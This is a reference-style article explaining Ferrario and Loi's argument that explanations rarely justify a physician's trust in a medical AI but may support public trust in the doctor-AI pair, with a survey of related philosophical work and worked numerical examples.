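# Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi on how explainability contributes to trust in AI

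## The claim that explanations build trust, and the authors' model of trust

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make machine-learning systems intelligible to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. Its researchers often justify this work by saying that explanations build trust. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi ask what conditions must be met for this to be true. They answer that explanations must support a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy, and that this belief must cause people to monitor the AI less. They argue that explanations are unlikely to build trust in this way for the person who uses an AI, such as a doctor with a diagnostic system, but may do so for the public's trust in a doctor who uses one.

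Both authors work on the ethics and epistemology of AI, usually with medicine as their example. According to the University of Zurich's profile *Andrea Ferrario*, Ferrario took a degree in physics and a doctorate in mathematics, then spent five years as a data consultant in financial services before moving into this field. Loi was at the Politecnico di Milano when the 2022 paper appeared. The two had already built a model of trust with the ethicist Eleonora Viganò, and their argument about explanations depends on it.

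### Explainability and a loose hypothesis

Ferrario and Loi use "explainability" to mean providing explanations, either of a model's individual outputs (local explanations) or of its inner workings (global explanations). If a bank's model refuses a loan, a local explanation might tell the applicant that the model would have approved her if her income were $5,000 higher. A global explanation might be a short decision tree that reproduces most of the model's decisions across all applicants and shows an auditor roughly how income and debt affect them. Some models, such as small trees and linear formulas, can be understood without a separate explanation. But Ferrario and Loi remark that a tree with a thousand nodes is arguably no more interpretable than other models.

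Writers on the subject have been less careful with the word "trust". In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) collected dozens of statements linking explainability to trust. They named the common assumption, that explainability is a suitable means for facilitating a stakeholder's trust, the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis. In three of the statements they quote, explaining "raises trust", artificial agents must explain their decisions "to gain trust", and explainability will "enhance trust at the user side". Ferrario and Loi also found "engender", "generate" and "build". These verbs leave unclear whether trust is a feeling, a belief or a way of behaving, and whether more of it is a good thing. Some more cautious authors write of "appropriate" trust, which is a different claim because the appropriate level may be lower than the present one.

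Kästner and colleagues reject the hypothesis in its general form, partly because experimental results are mixed and partly because an explanation could plausibly fail to increase trust. The user may already trust the system fully or may not understand the explanation. The explanation may also reveal a fault, in which case trust should fall. They therefore distinguish trust, an attitude of a person, from trustworthiness, a property of a system. They define a system as trustworthy to a person if it works properly in the context and that person would be justified in believing that it does. They argue that explanations can provide this justification whether or not they increase trust.

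Ferrario and Loi also care about justification, but they want to defend the claim that explanations build trust itself, so they must say what trust is.

### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

The model comes from *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò 2019, in print 2020). In it, an agent X relies on an agent Y to perform an action A, towards a goal G that matters to X, in a context C. Trust is always specific to the agents, action, goal and context involved. One of the paper's examples is a friend whom the speaker trusts on microbiology but would never trust to post a letter.

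X has *simple trust* in Y when X is willing to rely on Y and plans to do so without gathering or processing further information about whether Y is up to the job. The 2019 paper calls this information gathering "control", and the later papers call it "monitoring". Simple trust requires no belief about Y. A small child trusts its mother this way, and so does a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to the hotel when the two share no language. Time pressure can also produce simple trust, as when a manager gives a task to a new colleague without time to check their record.

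Y is trustworthy if it has features that give X objective reasons to rely on it without monitoring. X has *reflective trust* when X believes that Y is trustworthy. The belief can be false, and X can hold it with more or less confidence. *Paradigmatic trust* combines this belief with the willingness to rely on Y without monitoring, and Ferrario and colleagues suspect that it is what most people mean by "trust". The belief and the willingness can each be present or absent, which gives four cases, two of which they call deviant.

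| | X believes Y is trustworthy | X does not believe Y is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **X is willing to rely on Y without monitoring** | Paradigmatic trust | Deviant simple trust |
| **X is not willing to rely on Y without monitoring** | Deviant reflective trust | No trust |

Ferrario and Loi illustrate deviant reflective trust with two colleagues whose countries were once at war. Each concludes from their work together that the other is trustworthy, but still checks on the other because an instinctive suspicion will not go away.

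The same person can trust the same machine in different ways for different goals. Diana is a senior data scientist on a team of consultants building an AI-based product for a company. She helped design the system and understands how it behaves, so she can trust it paradigmatically to generate reliable predictions, because she has reasons to think it trustworthy and sees no need for more testing. Her earlier tests do not count against this, since only continued checking does. But she doesn't know enough about the business to judge whether the product will serve the company's overall goals, it is not her role to find out, and the consultancy needs the contract. For that goal she may have only deviant simple trust. If the model were inscrutable, she might not trust even its predictions, and would spend resources on monitoring it.

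The example also shows that simple trust depends little on whether the system deserves it. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that some end users are in Diana's second position for every goal, because learning enough data science to judge the system would take more effort than it is worth. Someone who hopes that explanations will "increase trust" among such users may be asking for more unsupported trust. In their 2022 paper, Ferrario and Loi rule this out by requiring paradigmatic trust in which the belief is justified and is caused by the system's actual trustworthiness, which they call JW-trust.

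### Trust as the opposite of monitoring

Several philosophers had already taken the absence of monitoring as the mark of trust, as *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) recounts. Annette Baier wrote in 2013 that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Mariarosaria Taddeo, modelling trust between artificial agents in 2010, treated trust as what lets one agent delegate to another without supervising it. Arnon Keren argued in 2014 that reasons for trusting someone, unlike reasons for merely relying on them, are essentially reasons against monitoring them.

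"Economizing" suggests a matter of degree, and the 2023 paper turns the idea into a measure. Monitoring, written m, is the cost in money of the checking and intervening that X plans at the start. Looking into Y's reputation before choosing Y does not count. Let p(m) be X's confidence that Y will achieve the goal given that much monitoring, G the gain from success (no longer the goal itself) and L the loss from failure. The stakes are then

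S = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

The word "stakes" is a little misleading, because S is X's expected net gain, whereas "high stakes" usually means a lot to lose. Two axioms relate trust to these quantities. Under the first, trust falls as planned monitoring rises, with everything else fixed. Under the second, trust rises with the stakes when monitoring, G and L are fixed, in which case the stakes can rise only if X thinks Y is more reliable.

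Loi and colleagues illustrate this with Claire, a chief executive who assigns her employees an innovation project. Success would bring G = $150,000 and failure would cost L = $100,000. She plans to spend m = $65,000 on monitoring and estimates the chance of success at 0.86. The stakes are 0.86 × 150,000 − 0.14 × 100,000, or $115,000.

To get from there to a level of trust, the authors assume that each additional dollar of monitoring lowers trust by an amount that depends on how much trust there is and is inversely proportional to the stakes. Trust starts at 1 when m is zero. They also need the shape of p(m), and for Claire they let confidence rise in a straight line until it reaches certainty. One question fixes the line: how confident would she be with no monitoring at all? Claire says 60 per cent. Her stakes without monitoring, which the authors call ε, are therefore 0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4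 × 100,000 = $50,000. With a further parameter q set to 2, the level of trust below the point of certainty is

t(m) = 1 / (1 + ln((m + ε)/ε))

For Claire this is 1 / (1 + ln(115,000/50,000)), or about 0.55, where 1 is full trust. Her confidence of success is higher, at 0.86, because so much of it comes from her own supervision. If she planned half the monitoring, the same formulas show that her confidence would fall to 0.73 and her trust would rise to 0.67. This opposite movement is the main thing the measure adds to the four-cell table, and a questionnaire that asks only how sure users are of a system's success would not detect it.

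However, the measure's precision depends partly on the kind of self-report it was meant to improve on. The parameter q sets how fast trust falls as monitoring grows, and with q close to 1 Claire's trust would be 0.43. To estimate q, the researcher has to ask her how much she trusts her team at small amounts of monitoring. The measure also assigns full trust to anyone who plans no monitoring and expects even a slight net gain. Loi and colleagues accept that high trust can arise without a belief in high trustworthiness, and they give the example of a worker who may be so poor at taking in feedback that supervising him is a waste of money. His employer leaves him alone with simple tasks *because* he is not very trustworthy. Little monitoring is therefore weak evidence of a good opinion, and anyone who wants to know whether an explanation has built trust has to find out why the monitoring stopped.

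### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers, including Hatherley (2020) in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argue that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. In one of Hatherley's examples, a burglar called Stan has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and relies on her to do it again. In another, Brendan, who is chronically ill, trusts Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years. It seems wrong to say that Stan trusts Jane in the same way. On the accounts that Hatherley surveys, Jane lacks the motive that trust requires, which is either goodwill towards the truster (Baier's view in 1986) or a readiness to take the truster's interests as one's own. Hatherley argues that a machine has no motives and cannot bear responsibility either. If an AI misses a fatal illness, people blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

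Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by checking AI against a list of conditions for trust. A person can have confidence in an AI, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But an AI has neither goodwill nor a commitment to anyone, so, like a broken lift, it can disappoint people but cannot betray them. Only "rational" accounts of trust, which require no more than a sensible prediction, fit machines, and Ryan holds that these accounts really describe reliance. He also worries that calling an AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from the companies that build and deploy it.

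Ferrario, Loi and Viganò replied to Hatherley in "Trust does not need to be human" (2021). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, we can discuss trust in medical AI if we avoid simply assuming that trust describes relations between humans. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, quote the article's definition of trust as the physician's willingness to rely on the AI without intentionally generating or processing further information about its capabilities. This definition does not involve goodwill or blame. It still distinguishes trust from reliance, because a doctor who relies on a system but checks every output does not trust it.

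The reply does not fully answer the Stan example. Once Stan stops watching the house, he relies on Jane's routine without monitoring it and believes he has good reason to. By the 2019 definitions, he therefore seems to trust her paradigmatically, which is the conclusion Hatherley's example is meant to rule out. In the 2023 paper, Loi and colleagues avoid this conclusion by restricting reliance to cases where both parties share the goal, since Jane does not share Stan's goal of burglary. But this restriction creates a difficulty for machines, because a diagnostic system can share a doctor's goal only in some thin sense, presumably that its designers built it for that task.

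The authors' model still has considerable advantages. It lets them apply one concept of trust to colleagues and to software without implying that software cares. It also makes "explainability fosters trust in AI" a testable claim, because researchers can observe whether explanations lead people to check the AI less. Ryan's worry about responsibility also loses some force, since trustworthiness in this sense places no duty on the machine, and Ferrario and colleagues say explicitly that its developers may still have moral obligations to those who trust it.

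Ferrario and Loi give up most of what made trust seem valuable. Hatherley fears that patients who depend on machines will lose a relationship with someone who wishes them well, and a new definition would not help them. Zanotti and colleagues ask whether the word "unmonitored" is enough to separate trust from reliance, and they doubt the matter can be settled, because the two camps disagree about which relationships count as trust. Their stronger complaint is that a purely epistemic notion, concerned only with performance and beliefs about it, leaves out fairness and respect for human autonomy. A skin-cancer classifier can perform very well in testing and still fail patients with dark skin. Ferrario and Loi's notion can handle the part of this complaint that concerns accuracy, if one specifies the goal and the patients carefully, but the rest of the complaint stands.

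Others doubt that the label matters much. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley that people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), an article on clinical reasoning, describes Ferrario and Loi's kind of trust as "a thinner species of reliance", though a workable one. The older idea of trust also persists. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an expert panel that included Ferrario agreed on a minimal definition of trusting an AI as giving it discretionary power over a specific task. The panel still described the person who trusts as vulnerable to betrayal.

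The dispute matters less for the claim about explanations than it first appears to. A reader who sides with Hatherley can drop the word "trust" and ask whether explanations give people good reason to rely on an AI with less checking, which is the question Ferrario and Loi go on to answer. Ferrario takes a similar approach in a later paper, "Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), listed on PhilPeople, where he proposes to get past the dispute by focusing on reliance and on whether it is appropriate, efficient and motivated by objective reasons.

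## Why explanations rarely justify a user's trust in the AI itself

On this account, explanations must meet three conditions to foster trust, one each for justification, causality and monitoring. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations will seldom meet all three when the person who trusts the AI is also its user.

### Believing an algorithm that nobody can follow

Many medical AI systems are "black boxes", which Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma define as algorithms that no person or group can examine closely enough to determine their inner states (quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). In their 2021 article, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, they ask how anyone could be justified in believing the results of such a system. They answer with computational reliabilism, a theory that philosophers first developed for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing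 an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes from "reliability indicators", so nobody has to follow the calculation itself. These indicators include technical robustness and compatibility with established computer-based science (Durán and Pozzi, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, 2025).

Medicine already relies on some treatments that nobody fully understands. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of paracetamol, which people have used and trusted for decades without a full explanation of how it relieves pain.

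Ferrario and Loi adopt computational reliabilism and stress that it requires tested reliability, not just an algorithm that happens to be accurate. This partly answers the objection in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the theory is only a starting point for people who act responsibly, since they cannot assume that a system's results are correct. Ferrario and Loi also provisionally equate an AI's trustworthiness with its reliability. They suggest that a doctor could test this by comparing the AI's diagnoses with those she would have made alone. But if the AI is more accurate than she is, many of the disagreements will be her own mistakes, and she would need biopsies or later outcomes to find out.

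Durán and Jongsma are unclear about whether explanations belong among the reliability indicators. They write in one place that more transparency is not always necessary, and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi remark that "confusion results", and think the claim that transparency is not necessary fits the theory better, at least where the reliability in question is that of the AI alone.

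### Trust that would change if the AI did

A justified belief can still be true by luck. Suppose a doctor reads a sound validation study of the classifier her hospital has bought, but the hospital has mistakenly installed a different version that happens to be just as accurate. Her belief that the installed classifier is accurate is justified and true, but she would believe the same thing if that version were useless.

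To exclude such cases, Ferrario and Loi use the account of trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021). On this account, trusting an AI means believing that it will uphold some "contract", a stated requirement such as accuracy or non-discrimination. The AI is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can uphold it. Trust is *warranted* if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by making a system better or worse and observing whether users' trust changes accordingly.

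JW-trust has to be both justified and warranted. Ferrario and Loi also describe a case of trust that is warranted but unjustified. A doctor stops validating an AI's outputs because a new feature lets him see summary statistics of its training data. Those statistics do not show him how often the outputs are right, so he now trusts the AI too much.

Jacovi and colleagues think explanations can increase trust in a model's correctness. Their argument reveals an ambiguity that Ferrario and Loi use in their own. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time, but an explanation could show that it is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. The explanation would not change the model's accuracy, but it would let a loan officer anticipate which scores are likely to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in correctness depends on access to the patterns that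 distinguish a model's correct cases from its incorrect ones.

Ferrario and Loi reply that the explanation has made the *use* of the model more reliable but hasn't changed the model itself. So it is unclear whether the loan officer has more reason to trust the model, or the public has more reason to trust the loan officer. They treat these as separate questions, and most of their paper builds on that distinction.

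### The definition and the four physicians

Monitoring is the third component of Ferrario and Loi's definition. On their account, explainability fosters trust in an AI if and only if it supports a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy and, because of that belief, leads to less monitoring than in the same situation without explanations. "Supports" here means that the explanation helps both to justify the belief and to cause it.

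The words "because of that belief" exclude some cases that look like trust. In one of Ferrario and Loi's examples, a physician has read about an AI's good test results in a journal and rightly believes it is trustworthy. He wishes he could supervise the AI but is not free to, so his belief is not the reason he doesn't monitor it.

They then cross the belief with the level of monitoring to get four physicians.

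| | Little or no monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy** | Trained physician | Careful physician |
| **No such belief** | Naïve physician | Sceptical physician |

The trained physician has used the AI many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its internal logic in depth with the engineers who designed it. He has JW-trust if he no longer checks the AI because of this knowledge. The naïve physician checks just as little, but only because colleagues spoke well of the system or its interface is easy to use. Even if he firmly believes that the system is trustworthy, he belongs in the lower row because his belief is neither justified nor warranted. The sceptical physician started the job a few days ago and has never used the tool. He has no grounds for a belief yet, so he checks a lot, which Ferrario and Loi consider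 perfectly reasonable.

The careful physician is harder to classify. He finds the AI useful but too unreliable to follow blindly, and believes it is trustworthy only if someone supervises it to catch obvious errors. But in the 2020 model of Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, being trustworthy means deserving reliance *without* monitoring. By that definition, he does not believe the AI is trustworthy, so he should move down a row. He also differs from the two formerly hostile colleagues in that model, since he checks the AI because he thinks it needs checking.

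The two texts are therefore in tension. The 2022 paper can place him in the upper row because it equates trustworthiness with reliability, and an AI can be fairly reliable and still need monitoring. Allowing for degrees of trust would also ease the tension, since Ferrario and Loi later describe him as trusting the AI moderately but not completely. Or one could say that he finds the AI and its supervisor trustworthy in combination. His classification matters because their positive case for explanations depends on this physician.

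### The case against explanations

Ferrario and Loi distinguish two stages at which a physician deals with an AI. *In-vitro* interactions come before clinical use and include measuring performance on test cases, comparing it with that of physicians and training future users. *In-situ* interactions take place in the clinic, where the AI's outputs bear on real patients. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

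1. To foster a user's trust, explanations must help justify the belief that the AI is reliable and, through this belief, justify less monitoring.
2. Explanations do not show how reliable an algorithm is. Validation does, and it does not depend on explanations.
3. In the clinic, explanations are useful for examining suspicious outputs, and examining outputs is a form of monitoring.
4. So explanations do not give the user good reason to monitor the AI less.

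The claim about reliability is easy to accept for explanations of single outputs. The loan applicant who fell $5,000 short still does not know whether the model was right to refuse her, let alone how often its refusals are right. Researchers often explain an opaque algorithm with a second, simpler model, but Durán and Pozzi add that this model may itself be biased or leave out something important. If a third model is needed to justify trust in the second, the same problem arises for the third. The regress ends only when people reach a model they can inspect for themselves or accept one without justification.

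However, the claim is too strong when a model has had little validation. Suppose two X-ray classifiers score equally well on the same small test set, and a global explanation shows that one depends heavily on a mark that a particular hospital prints in the corner of its images. A doctor at another hospital who sees this explanation learns something about that model's reliability that the test scores did not show. Ferrario and Loi say it would be unjustified to prefer an explainable model tested on limited data to an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more diverse, cases. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle what to do when both models have had the same limited testing.

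In a later paper, *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024), Ferrario points out that an AI's actual trustworthiness can decline after deployment as patients, drugs and data change, and that a doctor about to make a decision cannot rerun the designers' tests. She has to rely on certificates, similar images, colleagues' annotations and perhaps an explanation. Ferrario therefore judges the doctor's *credence*, her degree of confidence that the AI is trustworthy, by the whole process that formed it. The credence is justified if and only if that process tends to produce credences that match the AI's actual trustworthiness. We then have to find out by experiment whether explanations improve such a process, and we can't rule it out in advance.

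The claim that using explanations is itself a way of monitoring the AI is stronger. Ferrario and Loi list many other ways to monitor an AI in the clinic, including discussing an output with colleagues or patients, assessing the quality of the data and analysing errors. They conclude that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient to justify monitoring an AI less.

Explanations could reduce the effort of monitoring an AI without increasing trust in it. A doctor who used to ring a colleague about every doubtful scan might now glance at a highlighted image instead. Her total effort would fall because checking had become easier, but her opinion of the AI might be no higher than before. The definition rightly does not count this as trust, though a researcher who measured only the effort spent on monitoring would probably mistake it for trust.

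None of this predicts how people will behave. Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations may lead some "misguided" physician to check less, and say only that the resulting trust would not be justified and warranted. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* objects that explanations may raise trust whether or not the system deserves it, because people take the explanation itself as a sign of quality. This does not refute the definition, which concerns when trust is well founded. But it is a serious warning to designers who add explanations to gain trust, because explanations may be most likely to raise trust in this unjustified way.

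### Debugging, testing and learning over time

Engineers can use explanations to find and correct a model's errors. This makes the model more reliable and gives users better reason to trust it, so explanations seem to have fostered trust. Ferrario and Loi call this contribution indirect, because only the improved model's reliability justifies trust in it, and how the engineers achieved that reliability makes no difference to a physician using the model. This reply works well against the idea that users need to see explanations, but less well against an engineer who says that explanations helped to build trust, because in ordinary English people can foster something indirectly.

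A patient might also trust an AI itself because she has learned that its developers used explainability methods to test it before its release. Ferrario and Loi answer that testers can establish reliability without such methods, and that both physicians and the public can have other evidence of it. But even if these methods are unnecessary, a patient who knows nothing else about the AI surely gains some reason to trust it when she learns that someone looked for faults in it. The reply is convincing only if she can actually get better evidence.

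The most troublesome objection is that checking an AI today may show that it works well, and so justify checking it less tomorrow. Ferrario and Loi reply in a footnote that today's monitoring cannot raise trust in today's interaction. They say explanations can raise trust in future interactions, but only if the explanations led to the AI becoming more reliable during debugging and other methods then confirm the improvement. They call this contribution "indirect and inessential".

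This is too restrictive, as Ferrario and Loi's own example of the trained physician shows. He stopped checking the AI because he had learned its error patterns and discussed its internal logic with its engineers. He could stop without the AI improving, because he only had to discover how good it already was, and something very like an explanation helped him do that.

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025), Ferrario takes a more generous view of learning over time. He treats trust as a quantity present in every case of reliance, measuring how efficient that reliance is. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on it appropriately, meaning he follows its correct predictions and overrides its incorrect ones. His colleagues do this equally well, but Bob also studies the system's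 documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has a data engineer build him a special interface. He uses far more resources to achieve the same result, so his trust is lower.

The interface lets Bob estimate how accurate the AI is. Using the interface takes effort, which lowers his trust at the time, but what he learns may later justify relying on the AI with little or no monitoring. His trust can also rise even if he doesn't monitor the AI any less. His hospital requires certain checks whatever he thinks of the AI, but Ferrario holds that Bob still trusts it more if his confidence in it grows.

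Ferrario suggests a study of whether explanations have this effect. Researchers would give Bob and his colleagues either a standard AI or one with an added language model that presents counterfactual explanations (what would have had to differ for the output to change) in ordinary language. Over repeated use, they would record how often the doctors relied on the AI appropriately and how much trust they reported. Ferrario expects that trust might fall at first, because exploring the explanations takes effort, and wants to know whether it rises later. Doctors may also check the AI less because they are tired or used to it, so to test for JW-trust the researchers would need to vary the AI's reliability and see whether the checking changed with it.

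Ferrario revises part of the 2022 paper's conclusion, though he does not cite the paper or say that he has changed his mind. He no longer requires that explanations first improve the AI through debugging, and he allows trust to grow through confidence alone, whereas the 2022 definition requires the user to monitor the AI less. He also gives explainability modules as an example of a "trustworthiness property". In 2022, he and Loi said that it would beg the question to count explainability towards trustworthiness simply because someone had written it into the AI's contract.

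Time spent on an explanation still lowers trust during that use, and the later gains are only a hypothesis. Bob's interface does little to support this hypothesis, because it displays technical information such as retraining schedules, which is closer to a reliability indicator than to an explanation of why the AI classified an X-ray as it did.

### Other philosophers on explanation and trust

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that explainability is not necessary for the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI, though it is plausibly necessary for some kinds that are not. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of ABC's Philosopher's Zone, he explains that trust which depends on someone's goodwill requires understanding why they act as they do, and that current AI systems have no goodwill to understand.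 He says more modest trust, such as relying on something without constantly questioning it, requires only a good record. He imagines an alien device that turns out to be very good at recommending recipes. Someone who had used it for long enough could reasonably rely on it, even if it were impossible in principle to explain.

Baron's thesis is weaker than Ferrario and Loi's. He denies that trust *requires* explanations but thinks they make it easier to rely on a system. Ferrario and Loi deny that explanations usually justify more trust, so on their view making reliance easier may be dangerous. Ning Fan rejects even Baron's claim, arguing that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron against Fan.

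Durán and Pozzi argue that reliability alone does not justify trust. They class Ferrario's model as a "rational choice" account, whereas they understand trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as commitment or goodwill. They use computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to create, to account only for reliance. They describe a neural network that reportedly identifies criminals from their facial features with 95 per cent accuracy. Even if it is reliable, they argue, a judge could not trust it, because sentencing someone for the curve of their nose would violate due process. The example counts against equating trustworthiness with reliability. It is less of a problem for Ferrario's 2025 article, which includes fairness and safety in trustworthiness, and it does not support the idea that explanations would make such a system trustworthy.

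*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023), which describes itself as a natural extension of Ferrario and Loi's 2022 paper, asks what happens once explanations have fostered trust. A decision-maker has to examine an explanation critically to benefit from it, but someone who trusts the AI has put aside questions about its reliability and so would not read the explanations. The paper sees no way for one person to hold both attitudes at once. One of its suggestions is to divide the work, so that some people deliberate over the AI's outputs while others trust the AI.

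## How explanations can support public trust in a person using AI

A doctor usually reads a medical AI's output, compares it with her own opinion and decides what to do, so the quality of the decision depends on both the AI's accuracy and how well she uses it. Ferrario and Loi therefore turn from the doctor's trust in the AI to her patient's trust in the doctor and the AI together. They call this pair an *AI-user dyad* and treat it as a single unit that can be more or less reliable.

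In the earlier case the doctor was the one trusting the AI, but here the patient trusts the doctor and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi call the earlier case "artificial" intelligence and this one "augmented" intelligence, because here the AI supports human judgement instead of replacing it.

| | Artificial intelligence | Augmented intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustee (what someone trusts)** | The algorithm | The AI-user dyad |
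| **Trustor (who trusts it)** | The user, such as a physician | The public, such as a patient |
| **Reliability** | The algorithm is accurate and robust by itself | The algorithm as this person uses it leads to accurate and robust results |
| **Belief** | The physician believes the AI's output is reliable | The patient believes the AI-assisted physician's diagnosis is reliable enough by public and institutional standards |
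| **Monitoring** | The physician checks the AI less | The patient checks the dyad less |

A patient might check the dyad of doctor and AI by seeking a second opinion or repeating a test at another hospital. The definition of fostering trust stays the same, except that the dyad replaces the AI and the public replaces the user. The doctor's own checking of the AI still counts against her trust in it, but for her patient that checking is part of how the dyad works and may be a reason to trust the dyad.

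Even a very reliable AI makes mistakes. Ferrario and Loi suggest that a doctor who understands the AI better may be more likely to doubt it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. They are describing a careful doctor who keeps checking the AI.

### The dermatologist and the distant pixels

Their example is an experienced dermatologist who consults an AI that classifies images of skin lesions as cancer or not cancer. For one patient, he and the AI reach opposite conclusions. He would like to ignore the AI, but he knows that it is on average more accurate than doctors with his experience. So he runs an explainability method that highlights the pixels that contributed most to the AI's prediction, and they are far from the lesion. He judges from his medical knowledge that these pixels are very unlikely to have any causal connection with the nature of the lesion. He becomes more confident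 in his own diagnosis and overrules the AI.

Classifiers do sometimes work like this. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* describes one that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies, but did so by checking for snow in the background. A model can use the wrong part of an image and still be right most of the time, so the distant pixels do not show that the AI was wrong about this patient. Pixels on the lesion would not have shown that it was right, either. The dermatologist needs to know how often the AI is wrong when he disagrees with it and the highlighted pixels are away from the lesion, which he cannot learn from one image.

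### Trusting doctors not to trust the AI

If the dermatologist is right, his patient benefits because the doctor did not fully trust the AI. Ferrario and Loi describe this as an apparent paradox, in which the public can trust AI only if it can trust at least some users not to trust the AI fully. These attitudes are consistent because the patient trusts the dyad of doctor and AI, while the doctor withholds full trust from the AI. Airline passengers may similarly feel safer because the pilots monitor the autopilot.

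So if a hospital used explanations to overcome its doctors' doubts and make them more willing to accept AI, it could take away one of its patients' reasons for trust.

However, the public needs doctors who doubt the AI in the right cases, not in every case. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, radiologists said they would never completely trust AI, even after independent assessment and extensive testing of their own. One said, "I would always listen to myself." If a radiologist really did this every time, she and the AI together would be exactly as accurate as she is alone.

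### How selective the doubts have to be

A simple calculation for yes-or-no diagnoses shows how hard this is. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Ferrario and Loi's paper. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The user corrects a share *d* of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct outputs. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong output always gives the right one, and overruling a right output always gives the wrong one. The dyad's accuracy is therefore

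a + (1 − a)d − af

An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 100 errors across 1,000 patients, and a doctor with d = 0.40 corrects 40 of them. If she wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 900 correct outputs, she adds 18 errors, and the dyad's accuracy is 0.922. If she wrongly overrules 5 per cent, she adds 45, and the accuracy is 0.895, slightly below the 0.90 the AI achieves alone.

The user improves on the AI only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, d is the share of its errors that the user corrects and f is the share of its correct outputs that the user spoils. This threshold is 9 when the AI is 90 per cent accurate and 99 when it is 99 per cent accurate. In the second case, a doctor who caught 40 per cent of the errors would correct four diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so she would improve on the AI only if she spoiled no more than three of the 990 correct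 ones. The argument for the dyad of user and AI becomes harder to sustain as AI improves, and the dermatologist's AI is already more accurate than he is.

Suppose he overrules the AI whenever he disagrees with it and the highlighted pixels lie far from the lesion. With a 90 per cent accurate AI, this rule helps only if that combination is more than nine times as common among the AI's errors as among its correct outputs. It might be, but he would need a record of past cases to find out.

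Explanations can also improve a dyad without making it better than the AI alone. If they cut the rate at which the doctor wrongly overrules the AI from 10 to 5 per cent, with d still at 0.40, the dyad's accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.895. Ferrario and Loi could fairly say that explanations had made the dyad more reliable, but its patients would still have reason to prefer the AI's diagnosis alone.

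A missed melanoma is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor who overruled the AI only when it had found no cancer might lower the dyad's accuracy and still save lives. To judge her, we would have to weigh the two kinds of error separately.

According to Ferrario and Loi, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado doubts that doctors can detect an AI's errors at all, and holds that understanding the nature, distribution and source of error is key to an AI's reliability. In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (2022), Alvarado argues that accuracy and low cost would not be enough to justify trusting neural networks in place of radiologists, just as they would not be enough to justify trusting pigeons. He adds that the networks' reliability is not yet established. In the University of Oregon article, he also mentions a social obstacle, the attitude of "who are you to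 tell the math they're wrong?" A doctor with this attitude might notice an error and still defer to the AI.

Ferrario and Loi say that explainability could be key to the dyad's reliability if, and to the extent that, it makes physicians better at detecting AI errors. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that knowing a little about how these systems work makes it easier to tell when one might be misleading you. But Ferrario and Loi's condition is too weak, because an explanation that helps doctors catch more errors may also make them suspicious of more correct outputs. If the AI is 90 per cent accurate, each one-point rise in the percentage of correct outputs that doctors overrule cancels out a nine-point rise in the percentage of errors they correct.

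### Explanations as a substitute for test data

A patient cannot see how often her doctor correctly overrules the AI. Ferrario and Loi think explainability can partly make up for this. Researchers can test an AI on large datasets, but such data are harder to produce and evaluate for a particular physician using an AI. Even if the data existed, patients would probably not get to see them, because results showing that a physician was unreliable would stigmatize him and his hospital. Ferrario and Loi therefore consider explainability "a meaningful proxy for reliability" for the physician and AI together.

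This argument depends on a lack of evidence, and some of the missing evidence is now being collected. Smithsonian Magazine reports an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found AI-assisted colonoscopies reveal more polyps than conventional ones. The trials show that researchers can collect data on doctor-AI pairs, though not whether explanations helped or how good any one doctor is. Hospitals could also publish average results without shaming anybody.

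Ferrario and Loi dismissed explanations as evidence of the AI's own reliability because validation is available and does not depend on them. By the same reasoning, explanations should stop serving as a proxy for the dyad's reliability once good data on dyads are available. They might still serve as one for a while when a doctor has just started or a supplier has just updated the AI, since older results may no longer apply.

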